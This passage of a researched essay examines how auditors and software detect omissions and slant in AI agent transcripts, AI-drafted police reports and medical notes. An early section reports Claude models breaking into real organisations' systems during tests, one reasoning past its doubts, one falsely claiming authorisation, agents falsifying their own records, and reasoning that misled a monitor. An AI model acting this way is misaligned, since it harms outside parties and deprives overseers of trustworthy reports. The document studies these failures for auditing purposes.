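Most of the increase remained when the researchers removed the transcripts and supplied only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. The auditor models apparently gained more from a description of what to look for than from evidence of what the target had done, so the increase may not show that records of past behaviour help an auditor find more. It disappeared when the researchers framed reward hacking differently, and neither the transcripts nor the abstract had a consistent effect on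 the other two behaviours.

The same model could do well in one audit and badly in another because of a paragraph in the auditor's prompt. Every score in both audits could link to a genuine transcript, and a reader who followed all the links still wouldn't learn why the results differed. The report would also have to state what the auditor was given, including its prompt.

### What the prompt told Anthropic's models

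The hardest part of judging an agent's behaviour may be deciding how far the circumstances excuse it. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models' task was to break into invented targets. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration let the models reach the internet.

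This context seemed to excuse the models. A model told that everything around it is simulated may reasonably mistake a real company for part of the exercise, and the models' written reasoning often described the internet as fake. Anthropic concluded on 30 July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped after recognising a real target. The July report disclosed the unfavourable facts too, including that another model, Claude Mythos 5, had noted early on that its plan would be wrong if the internet were real, and had then reasoned its way out of that concern.

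On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that reading. It now thought the models had been reckless, and that their reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The new assessment relied on experiments as well as a closer reading. In one experiment, researchers took the results that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% that way. This comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the question prompted the copies to consider whether the systems were real, and they saw each result without the earlier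 context, which included the statement that there was no internet access.

A second experiment avoids most of this problem. The researchers restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan, kept the earlier context, and added stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. The prompt can explain why the model started with the wrong idea, but it's a poor excuse for continuing despite these signs. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet made the model drop the original plan every time, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

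Claude Opus 4.7 justified its actions differently. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. In replays, more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model engaged with the real system from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero. An auditor who asked only whether Opus 4.7 knew the target was real would have missed the most important question, whether it thought it had permission.

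The third model's decision to stop counted in its favour in July, but it was weaker evidence than it seemed. When researchers replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The July report was right that the model had stopped, but that may have been luck. The researchers had to run the model again to find this out, because a more careful reading of the transcript could not have shown it.

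Anthropic also interrupted replays to question the models, which is the closest an agent gets to a right of reply. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when researchers told it the answer was a private note that operators wouldn't read. Opus 4.7 claimed to have authorisation 75% of the time, but when researchers asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none. An agent's account of itself may help an auditor decide what to investigate, but it isn't proof of what happened.

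A model's reasoning can also mislead monitoring software. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning would have hidden the third model's incident, because the monitor caught that one only when the model described the harm. Auditors could run a scanner with and without the reasoning and read the transcripts on which the results differ.

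Anthropic relied heavily on language models to grade the replays and couldn't check every grade by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in the exact rates. It was also investigating its own product, although its revised conclusion is less favourable to the company than its first. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check the new reading against it.

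### Transcripts that the search missed

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. The company discovered them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found no further incidents as serious as the four.

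The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that the January incident still went unnoticed until August. If a search never covers a transcript, no summary will link to it.

Outside auditors can follow links only as far as the company lets them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed part of an August report using only the report itself. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but did neither. METR's agreement for the four incidents covers conversations with staff and transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level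 access to its internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

According to The Decoder, METR says investigators also need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce what happened. Anthropic's review supports this, since replays were a major reason its verdict changed.

At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. After they questioned how the company had put the data together and pointed out that it was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. But it allowed them to publish only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. Unlike them, readers of the published report can't check its statements against the transcripts.

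They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of their own records, though only on a small scale. A link to such a passage would lead to a false record of what the agent did, so auditors need at least one log that the agent can't alter.

### Links that nobody opens

Critics of linked summaries object that a link helps only if someone opens it. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people look for failures in a shopping chatbot, with and without help from AI agents. With help, the average success rate of their attempts to make the chatbot fail rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But they often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. Some of those assessments may have needed no change, so this doesn't prove carelessness. Still, these people had held the conversations themselves, and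 someone facing a 300,000-token transcript of a conversation they took no part in has even more reason to accept the summary.

The researchers also interviewed four practitioners who would have to act on such audits. The practitioners wanted more than a summary of failures, and asked what the auditors had covered, how each finding came about and whether anyone could reproduce it.

An auditor who opens every link in a summary may still reach the wrong conclusion. If the summary lists a database deletion and links to message 412, the auditor will find the deletion there, exactly as described. But if the summary omits that the user gave permission for the deletion in message 2, no link will lead the auditor to that message.

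Developers could reduce this risk by requiring each report on an agent to list its instructions, its permissions, any description of its surroundings in the prompt, and any later corrections. Each entry would link to a message or read "none found". An entry reading "Permissions: none found" would at least prompt the auditor to look for permissions before failing the agent. The software might still overlook message 2, so auditors would need to read some transcripts from the beginning to learn how often "none found" is wrong.

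## Whether people or software notice what a report leaves out

An auditor who misses message 2 fails an honest agent, and an officer who forgets the receipt signs a report that makes an innocent man look evasive. Sign-off, automated checks and linked summaries all assume that a reviewer will usually notice what is missing. If that is true, these measures can provide most of the protection against misleading reports. Otherwise, the observed party matters much more, because he often knows at once what was left out.

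### Why a gap is hard to see

A checker can test each statement in a report against the record, but that doesn't test for what the report leaves out. Lawyers who draft with AI face the same problem, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026). They can catch an invented case by looking it up, but have to redo the research to find a binding decision that the software missed. One New York judge has called filings that omit decisions from the state's own appeals courts a major problem with AI-generated work.

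*From Process to Evidence* concludes that reviewing the output can't deal with omissions even in principle. This goes slightly too far, because readers can notice when a detail they expect is missing. A sergeant who reads that a man broke a window may ask whose window it was. But this helps only with questions the reader would think to ask. An officer who reads the line about the garage is much less likely to ask whether it comes from a novel.

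### Missing lines in poems and lists

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) was the first general test of whether language models notice omissions. It gave 14 models poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, each with a copy missing about a tenth of the lines, and asked which lines were missing. The task required no judgement about what matters, and an ordinary file-comparison program can do it almost instantly. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score (the combined measure of precision and recall) of 71%, and no model scored above 40% on the code.

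The researchers then reversed the test for three of the models, adding lines from Harry Potter books instead of deleting any. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored about 99% at finding added lines in poems, compared with 30% at finding missing ones. Real false additions, such as an invented detail in a police report, are harder to spot than a Harry Potter line in a poem. The models also tended to do worse at finding missing lines when fewer were missing, which suggests they could struggle to notice when a report lacks one decisive fact.

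Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these models process text. A model works out which parts of a text matter by comparing them with one another, and a deleted line leaves nothing to compare. When the researchers put a marker in each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, although the markers also reveal where the gaps are. Markers wouldn't help with real reports, because anyone who knew where to put one would already have found the omission.

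Those models are now old, but newer ones may have improved less than they seem to. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, such as synonyms for a word. Small models caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. They suggested about one addition per list even when nothing was missing, but when two entries were missing, they found them only 10% to 15% of the time.

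GPT-5.1, a far more capable model, caught wrong entries only about one and a half times as often as missing ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* attributes most of this apparent progress to the model being more willing to add things, rather than better at finding the specific missing entry. Similarly, a reviewer who wrote "further context may be needed" on every police report would flag every report with an omission, but wouldn't help anyone identify what was missing.

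### Medical notes with one fact removed

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note, much as Draft One drafts a police report. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. The usual automated check is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the transcript and the note and looks for errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these judges notice omissions.

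The researchers needed notes with a known gap. They couldn't use clinicians' notes as the standard, because all 98 they checked differed from their transcripts in some way that mattered. They therefore had models list the facts in each transcript and repair the note until it contained them all. They then made 500 altered copies, each with a single error. In 298, they removed the main statement of a fact, such as an allergy to an antibiotic, and in the other 202 they added or changed something. The consultations were simulated or scripted.

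The eight judge designs combined three choices. The prompt asked the judge to check either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. The judge either answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked once, or asked eight times and combined the answers.

Their first measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note lower than its complete version, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.50. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

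In practice a judge sees only one version of a note. Among the designs that gave a score, the best flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two of the yes/no designs flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete ones.

Fox and colleagues tried the obvious ways to make a judge catch more omissions. They started with a judge their own company used, whose prompt said omissions were not errors. Deleting that instruction didn't help. Telling the judge to report important omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%, but it still wrongly flagged 12% of complete notes. Asking eight times instead of once helped a little with pairs of notes, but didn't make any design usable on single notes. They also used a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Its best prompt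 for an ordinary judge was no better than the original on notes the program hadn't used.

These results come mainly from one OpenAI model, which had to answer briefly and without reasoning first. When it was allowed to reason, one design's score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, but its score on added and altered content rose too, so the gap remained. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on single notes, flagging about 20% of those with an omission and 2% of complete ones, but it was also far better at catching added or altered content than omissions. More capable models may therefore catch more omissions but still miss most of them.

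### Checking a report fact by fact

The question "Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing in particular to look for. Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing it with many small questions about things the judge could look for:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the facts that matter.
2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts from the list, then grades the importance of the rest.
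3. For each fact, a model checks whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent, and names that fact.

Keeping the note out of the first step prevents its version of events from influencing the list. The third step replaces the search for an omission with a search for something present, a task language models do well.

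The last step matters because it catches more omissions. The software could instead have scored each note by the share of facts it contained and flagged low scores, but the lists had about 38 facts on average, so a single omission barely changed the score. In a test on a smaller set of notes, scoring caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%, using the same answers and with the same rate of false alarms. An audit that reports "97% complete" could therefore be missing the one fact that would reverse its verdict.

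For their second method, the researchers used a prompt from the prompt-rewriting program that told the judge to list the facts and check each one in a single answer. It did badly at first because the judge had no room to carry out the instruction. Once the judge had room to reason, the method caught more omissions than the four-step method and cost about 5 cents a note instead of 45. But it returns only a score, so a reviewer still has to find out what is missing.

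| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs, giving a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best of the eight designs, answering yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Four-step check | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking in one answer | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 incident reports lack an important fact, and that the four-step check does as well on them as it did on the medical notes. It would flag about 49 of the 200, along with 22 complete reports, so about two in three flags would be right. But it would miss the other 151, so about 16% of the unflagged reports would lack an important fact, compared with 20% of all the reports. With the one-answer method, the figure would be 14%. A flag is therefore well worth investigating, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that a report is complete.

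The four-step check resembles the way the researchers built their test, which could make it look better than it is. They also devised the check themselves and sell software for evaluating AI. They offer some evidence against this worry. A much cruder fact-listing method, with its own prompts, separated flawed notes from complete ones about as well. One of the researchers, a physician, also judged ten notes on which the four-step check and the best ordinary judge had disagreed, and sided with the four-step check every time without knowing which verdict came from which.

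Real notes were harder to check. On 261 notes from three commercial scribes, the four-step check flagged 52% of those with a verified omission and 22% of those in which an earlier review had found nothing wrong, though that review may have missed omissions in some of them. The one-answer method flagged 85% of the first group and 44% of the second. After the researchers reset its threshold, it flagged 32% and 5%. A police department would have to set its own threshold, using reports it knew to be complete, rather than copy one from a medical study.

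### The method on an incident report

Here is an invented police report that software has drafted from a body camera's audio:

"At 9.40 p.m. a neighbour reported a man breaking the rear window of 14 Mill Lane. I found Daniel Reyes inside. He admitted breaking the window with a hammer and said he had been drinking. I detained him."

A model that read only the transcript might produce this list, and a second model could then check the report against it:

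| Fact in the transcript | Importance | In the report? |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour saw a man break the window | Critical | Yes |
| Reyes admitted breaking it with a hammer | Critical | Yes |
| Reyes rents the house, as his landlord confirmed over speakerphone | Critical | No |
| He had lost his keys | Supporting | No |
| He had drunk two beers with dinner | Supporting | Partly |
| He offered to pay for the glass | Minor | No |

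Every sentence of the report is true, so a judge that checked only whether each sentence was supported would pass it. The four-step check would flag that the report leaves out the tenancy, which the officer could confirm from the recording in a minute.

Suppose the report has a second section, headed "Follow-up", which says that the landlord confirmed Reyes's tenancy and will repair the window. The software finds the tenancy there and raises no flag. But a busy prosecutor who reads only the account of the arrest will still think Reyes is a burglar.

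Neither of Fox and colleagues' methods reliably detected the removal of a fact's main statement when the note restated the fact elsewhere. The researchers made 57 test notes of this kind, each with a full restatement left in. The four-step check flagged none of them, and the one-answer method flagged four, about the same rate at which it wrongly flagged complete notes. The remaining restatement was nearly always under a different heading. These omissions also lose the least information, since anyone who reads the whole note can find the fact. The researchers suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this.

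The four-step check was also worse than the ordinary judges at catching additions. If the draft had included an added claim that Reyes threatened the neighbour, every fact on the list would still have been where it was before, so a department would need a separate check for faithfulness.

### Measuring a summary's dependence on a fact

In the methods above, a model decides whether a fact is present, and it can be wrong. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, instead calculate how likely a model is to write a given summary after reading a given source. They then change one fact in the source, keep the summary the same and recalculate the likelihood.

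In the Mill Lane case, they might change "I rent this place" to "I clean this place". If the report mentions that Reyes is a tenant, it now conflicts with the transcript, and its likelihood should fall. If the report never mentions the tenancy, the change should make little difference. The measure is

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

where S is the summary, X is the original source, X′ is the altered one, and ℓ is the average logarithm of the probability of each token in the summary. A small Δ suggests that the summary omits the fact.

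The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where only one summary in each pair contained a certain fact. They averaged the results of up to three different changes to each fact. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen summary with the omission looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.50 is again no better than guessing. The four models they used scored between 0.76 and 0.83, while the best method that only compared texts scored 0.64.

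But the likelihood also changed when the researchers reworded a fact without changing its meaning. After they subtracted this effect, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, so much of the signal had come from wording. The method could replace the third step of the fact-by-fact check, but someone must first decide that a fact such as the tenancy is worth checking.

### Learning from what doctors include

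*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to choose which facts to include in a summary. A hospital record can run to hundreds of pages, and most of it doesn't belong in a summary of the patient's stay. Doctors have written such summaries for decades, and each one shows what a doctor thought worth including. The researchers took 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 hospital admissions and used a language model to label which ones the doctor's summary reflected. They then trained a smaller model to predict these labels for new patients.

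To check an AI-written summary, the system picks the 100 sentences that a doctor would most likely have covered. A language model then looks for each one in the summary, and the system lists those it can't find. This costs between 3 and 13 cents a summary. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suggestions for each of 25 admissions, without knowing which of two systems had made them. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten suggestions per summary as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 for the other system, which used a language model to judge importance. Most of the top suggestions were therefore useful, but the comparison didn't measure how many omissions the system missed.

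### How well people do

In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some of which contained planted errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. So people may not share the models' particular weakness with omissions, but the physicians missed most errors of both kinds.

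These physicians didn't have the source document. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which clinicians who had the source found about half of the omissions. In a third study, radiologists found between 42% and 92% of the words missing from X-ray and scan reports, where the rest of the sentence often shows that something is wrong. The tasks differ too much to rank the results, but the studies suggest that reviewers should have the full record. In the novelist's case, a reviewer would need access to the third message, and might still not scroll up to it.

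In a related test, Ian Adams and his colleagues gave 92 senior police officers a set of 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, according to the ACLU. The officers had spent an average of 22 years approving reports, but they were no better than chance at telling which ones AI had helped to write. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, by about as much as moving a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. Because the study tested five qualities, this difference (p = 0.038) could still be due to chance. The officers approved both kinds of report equally often.

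Completeness was one of the five qualities, but a supervisor who has just the report can judge only whether it looks complete. The Mill Lane report looks complete because it has a time, a witness, a confession and a weapon.

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report of the incident that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details damaged their memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. This supports the ACLU's worry about officers who read a draft before giving their own account, although the participants had read about the incident rather than witnessed it.

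Spearing and colleagues found that having people actively monitor the report for errors and showing them body-camera footage were both largely effective safeguards. Looking for errors may work less well for omissions. Footage could help people notice both, if it shows the missing fact and somebody watches that part.

None of these experiments removed an important fact from a police report and counted how many officers noticed. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), which examines AI systems that interpret body-camera recordings, criticises evaluations of such tools for measuring user acceptance and time saved instead of whether the output is true to the evidence. Departments could run the missing experiment cheaply with old recordings and reports.

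### No agreed list of facts that clear people

Doctors broadly agree that a note should mention a drug allergy, whoever the patient is, while police forces and employers lack that kind of agreement about their reports. Even so, when Fox and colleagues had two advanced language models grade the importance of the same medical details, their grades agreed barely more than chance would predict. The kappa score was 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A different pair of models, given written grading rules, reached 0.66.

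No one has agreed on similar rules for facts that might clear somebody. Such facts can be as different as a receipt, a broken scanner, a jealous narrator and a user's remark that a database is only a test copy. How much a fact matters also depends on the accusation. Reyes's tenancy is decisive if the police suspect him of burglary, but much less so if they suspect him of assaulting the neighbour. Software could still list the facts without seeing the report, but it would need the accusation to grade them.

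Training a model on past police reports, as Lin and colleagues did with hospital summaries, could make matters worse. If officers have often left out suspects' explanations, the model would learn that they don't belong in a report. It would be better to train on cases in which prosecutors later dropped a charge, or a tribunal reinstated a worker, because of a fact the report had left out. But there are far fewer of these cases, and they include only omissions that somebody found.

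Software could check for familiar legal answers to an accusation, such as consent, self-defence, ownership and honest mistake, and also for any explanation the person gave at the time. These checks would catch the tenancy and probably the novel. They might miss the shopkeeper's instruction to take a box out through the back door if a model classified it as small talk.

A fact-by-fact check also requires the full record. A police officer with only one line from a chatbot company can't run one, and neither can a driver whose employer has kept only the clip. *From Weapons to Events* warns that automated review would mostly help the police, who hold the footage, the output and the logs, while defendants see them only through disclosure. But if Reyes's lawyer gets the recording, she can run the same check, and she already knows to look for the tenancy.

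## Whether AI selection is more one-sided than human selection

If reviewers miss most omissions, it matters whether the omissions favour one side. Software that left out facts at random would sometimes hurt Daniel Reyes and sometimes help him, but if it mostly left out facts in suspects' favour, it would hurt nearly everyone it reported.

AI reports could lean towards guilt and still lean less than the human reports they replace. For example, an AI draft could be fairer than what a tired or angry officer would have written.

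Software that flags threats is designed to find a person's worst line, so its excerpts tend to make the person look guilty. A neighbour who calls the police also quotes the worst line, but has rarely searched a thousand messages to find it. The direction of bias in AI summaries is harder to predict.

### Summaries written for one side

The best evidence on which way AI summaries slant comes from court rulings. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had the language models OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 rulings by Switzerland's highest court. Half were criminal cases. For each criminal case, the models wrote separate summaries for a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and no particular reader.

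Other models then listed the facts and the steps of legal reasoning in each ruling, labelled each item as good, bad or neutral for the defendant, and checked which summaries included it. The score is the share of favourable items that a summary kept, minus the share of unfavourable ones. A summary that kept 60% of the facts that helped the defendant and 55% of those that hurt him would score +5 percentage points. The researchers used the same method to score summaries written by human experts for a Swiss law blog.

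| Summary of a criminal case | Facts | Court's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No role given | +4.7 to +4.8 | −4.4 to −6.1 |
| For a judge | +2.6 to +3.0 | −7.1 to −9.7 |
| For a prosecutor | +0.1 to +1.9 | −9.3 to −10.5 |
| For a defence lawyer | +1.2 to +4.1 | −2.5 to −3.6 |
| Human experts' blog | +1.2 to +4.1 | −3.7 to −6.2 |

(The two figures in each cell come from two different models that did the labelling.)

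Swiss prosecutors have a legal duty to consider evidence on both sides, so the prosecutor's prompt asked for exculpatory facts as well as incriminating ones. The facts in the resulting summaries were nearly balanced, but the reasoning was more slanted against the defendant than in any other kind of summary. Cho and colleagues conclude that summaries tend to favour the assigned side even when the prompt asks for balance. But they didn't test a prosecutor's prompt without that request, so we don't know how much it helped.

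The differences are also small compared with the variation between versions of the analysis. The prosecution had won 57% of the criminal cases, so a good summary would often keep the arguments that beat the defence.

Readers noticed the slant in o1's summaries. Three people with Swiss legal training judged summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. They considered all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries.

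The blog includes a rare comparison with human experts. Models given no role were about as balanced as the experts, and slightly more favourable to defendants on the facts. When the prompt told them to act as prosecutors, they became more one-sided about the reasoning. This matters for police software because its vendors also write hidden prompts. On RTI International's podcast, the data scientist Anthony Berghammer said that such a prompt might be as simple as "you are a police expert in this area". Nobody outside the companies knows how often prompts like this affect what a draft leaves out.

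Software also has far more room to be selective with a body-camera recording than with a ruling, because the recording contains everything anyone said, while the ruling contains only facts that the court accepted or that neither side disputed.

### Charity towards a whistleblower

Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a scenario in which a doctor, Schmitt, bills an insurer for treatment he never gave. His colleague Dr Bauer finds out and either keeps quiet or tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. The researchers asked Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, to rate Bauer's possible motives on a six-point scale, and compared its answers with those of people in earlier studies.

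When Bauer reported the fraud, the model rated him 0.9 to 1.2 points less self-interested than people did, and 0.5 to 1.0 points less eager to harm his colleague. Four Claude models also rated him lower on both motives than people did.

The difference was starker when people and the model answered in their own words about a similar case at an insurance company. Depending on what the employee did, 8.5% to 16.3% of people suggested that he wanted to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues, compared with at most 1% of the model's answers. Wu and Shi also measured the model's internal activity and found no sign that it represented malice internally but left it out of its ratings.

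There are several reasons to doubt that the model would be as charitable to suspects in incident reports. Most people admire whistleblowing. When Bauer kept quiet, the model gave him lower ratings for duty and concern for others than people did, so it wasn't charitable to someone who had arguably behaved badly. Nobody asked it about Schmitt, the closest equivalent to a suspect.

Incident reports also tend to include a motive. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, 55% to 93% of the model's answers mentioned malice. A neighbour who tells police "he's always hated me" adds the same kind of sentence to the transcript. If models are especially generous to people who report wrongdoing, that might help the neighbour more than the suspect.

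### Vendors with other products to protect

A company that sells report-writing software may care how its other products appear in the reports. Axon and Motorola both sell AI report writers and licence-plate readers. Axon also sells Tasers and drones, and Motorola sells face recognition. Stanley argued in August 2026 that such companies have the motive and the means to make their software leave their equipment out of reports or describe it favourably.

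He found a precedent in old training slides from Vigilant, a plate-reader company that Motorola bought in 2019. In them, Vigilant recommended that officers leave the plate reader out of their reports where they could. This kind of omission can hurt a suspect. If the plate reader got a digit wrong and the officer reported only stopping the car, a defence lawyer has no reason to ask about the plate reader.

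There is no documented case of report-writing software doing this, and Stanley doubts that any company has tried it yet. The documented case involves advice to human officers, who could ignore it. An instruction in a hidden prompt would apply to every draft without the officer knowing.

### How people slant footage

People can change how guilty someone looks without leaving out any of his words. In experiments that began in the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Lassiter and his colleagues showed viewers the same confession filmed from different angles. Viewers who saw mainly the suspect thought the confession was more voluntary than those who saw the suspect and the interrogator equally did. Later experiments found the same bias in judges and police officers.

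The choice of camera also affects how people judge the police. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* reports eight experiments in which people watched an incident from one of the two viewpoints. An officer's actions seemed less deliberate in footage from the officer's own body camera, partly because the wearer is hardly visible. In one experiment, telling viewers that the person shot was innocent and a father of two made no significant difference to how intentional the act seemed. Body camera footage may therefore favour the officer whether a person or a program writes the report.

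The evidence on slow motion is mixed. Caruso and colleagues found that a violent act looks more intentional in slow motion, perhaps because the person seems to have more time to think. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that referees who watched hard tackles in slow motion chose harsher penalties. But *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* found no significant difference in how elite officials rated intent. Training may protect officials from the effect, but jurors and most managers don't have that training.

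Slow motion can also help the person who used force. In 1991, a bystander filmed Los Angeles police officers beating a motorist, Rodney King. According to *Slow motion in films and video clips*, playing the footage slowly made the violence look less harmful and King's part in it more active.

None of these experiments tested AI, and a program that assembles clips could make the same choices. But the experiments show that handing the editing to a person doesn't make it neutral. How often people choose the more damaging version in practice is unknown.

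### What officers leave out of their own accounts

Human reports can be badly one-sided too. After George Floyd died in May 2020, Minneapolis police issued a statement headed "Man Dies After Medical Incident During Police Interaction". It said officers had handcuffed him and noticed he seemed to be in medical distress. It didn't mention that one of them had knelt on his neck for more than nine minutes, which a bystander's video showed. The case is famous because the omission was extreme, so it can't show how often ordinary reports mislead.

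Unlike software, officers may also have a reason to slant a report, since doing so can protect them from a complaint. *Law and (rec)order*, a study of memory and body cameras, mentions a concern that officers could use what a recording shows, or fails to show, to make up details. Boivin and Gendron's experiment found many more errors in reports written without the footage, but the number of errors doesn't show whom they favoured.

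On the other hand, officers notice things a microphone can't pick up, and these can count for or against a suspect. Christian Quinn, the former deputy chief, said on the RTI podcast that a report should mention if somebody was sweating, nervous or looking around, because some people lie. Leaving out what officers see therefore doesn't always hurt the suspect. In the case of the man with the jacket, audio alone would omit both the receipt that clears him and the nervousness that made him look suspicious.

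*From Weapons to Events* tested several video-analysis systems on 27 British police recordings totalling 118 minutes. Of the events that the best overall system reported, 13.6% weren't supported by the recording. It also attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. If an officer says "I'll break your arm" and the software assigns the line to the suspect, the report presents the person who was threatened as the one who made the threat. The reverse could happen just as easily, and the researchers didn't measure which was more common. Officers didn't write reports on the same recordings, so nobody knows whether they would have done better.

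A trained observer who rides along with the police is the closest thing to a neutral human standard. *Artificial intelligence in police research* compared such observers' measurements of police encounters with an AI system's. Each of the system's five measures matched at least one of the observers' to some extent, but several of the observers' measures had no counterpart in the system's. The study is about measuring behaviour for research, so it doesn't show which facts a written report would leave out.

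### Blind comparisons of finished reports

Axon has compared reports written with and without its software. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, had 24 experts rate 113 pairs of reports without knowing which was which. The reports written with the software's help scored better on terminology and coherence. The scores that matter most here barely differed:

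| | With AI help | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.83 | 3.73 |
| Neutrality | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Objectivity | 4.12 | 4.11 |

Most of the researchers work for Axon, which is a reason for caution, but they chose experts whose background in equity and inclusion in law enforcement might help them notice a slant.

The independent test by Adams et al. was less favourable. In it, 92 senior officers gave 354 ratings of 80 reports from a randomized trial. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate and less complete, and scored them lower on all six measures. If the measures were independent, this would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. But the same people gave all six ratings, and someone who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on everything, so chance is a likelier explanation than that figure suggests. The officers approved only about 22% of the reports of either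 kind, so they weren't lenient.

The two studies therefore disagree slightly about completeness, and neither found a large difference. Both are limited because a calm, well-organised report could score highly on neutrality by leaving out the awkward facts.

Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) also reports that the company compared mistakes, omissions and incriminating words across races and found no statistically significant differences. This comparison doesn't test for a general tendency to make people look guilty, because software that did so equally for every race would show no difference.

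### Two statements from one interview

A British trial allows a closer comparison because some of its AI and human statements came from the same interviews. In *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) studied an early version of ADA, which Hertfordshire police used to draft statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse.

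In one case, the AI draft says that a man assaulted the witness "by attempting to strangle me" and stopped of his own accord. The officer's version says that the man pinned her down with his hands around her neck, didn't squeeze and let go after a few seconds. The AI draft gives the act a more serious name and omits two details that would make it sound less severe. But the matching AI passage also omits that the man had become aggressive when she refused him money, which the officer's version includes, so neither version is consistently harsher.

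Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also compared the language of 14 AI statements with that of eight human ones. The AI statements scored much lower on context (p = 0.0001), a measure of writing style that reflects roughly how closely a text is tied to a particular situation. The lower scores are not direct evidence that the AI statements lost exculpatory facts, because a statement could score well and still omit them.

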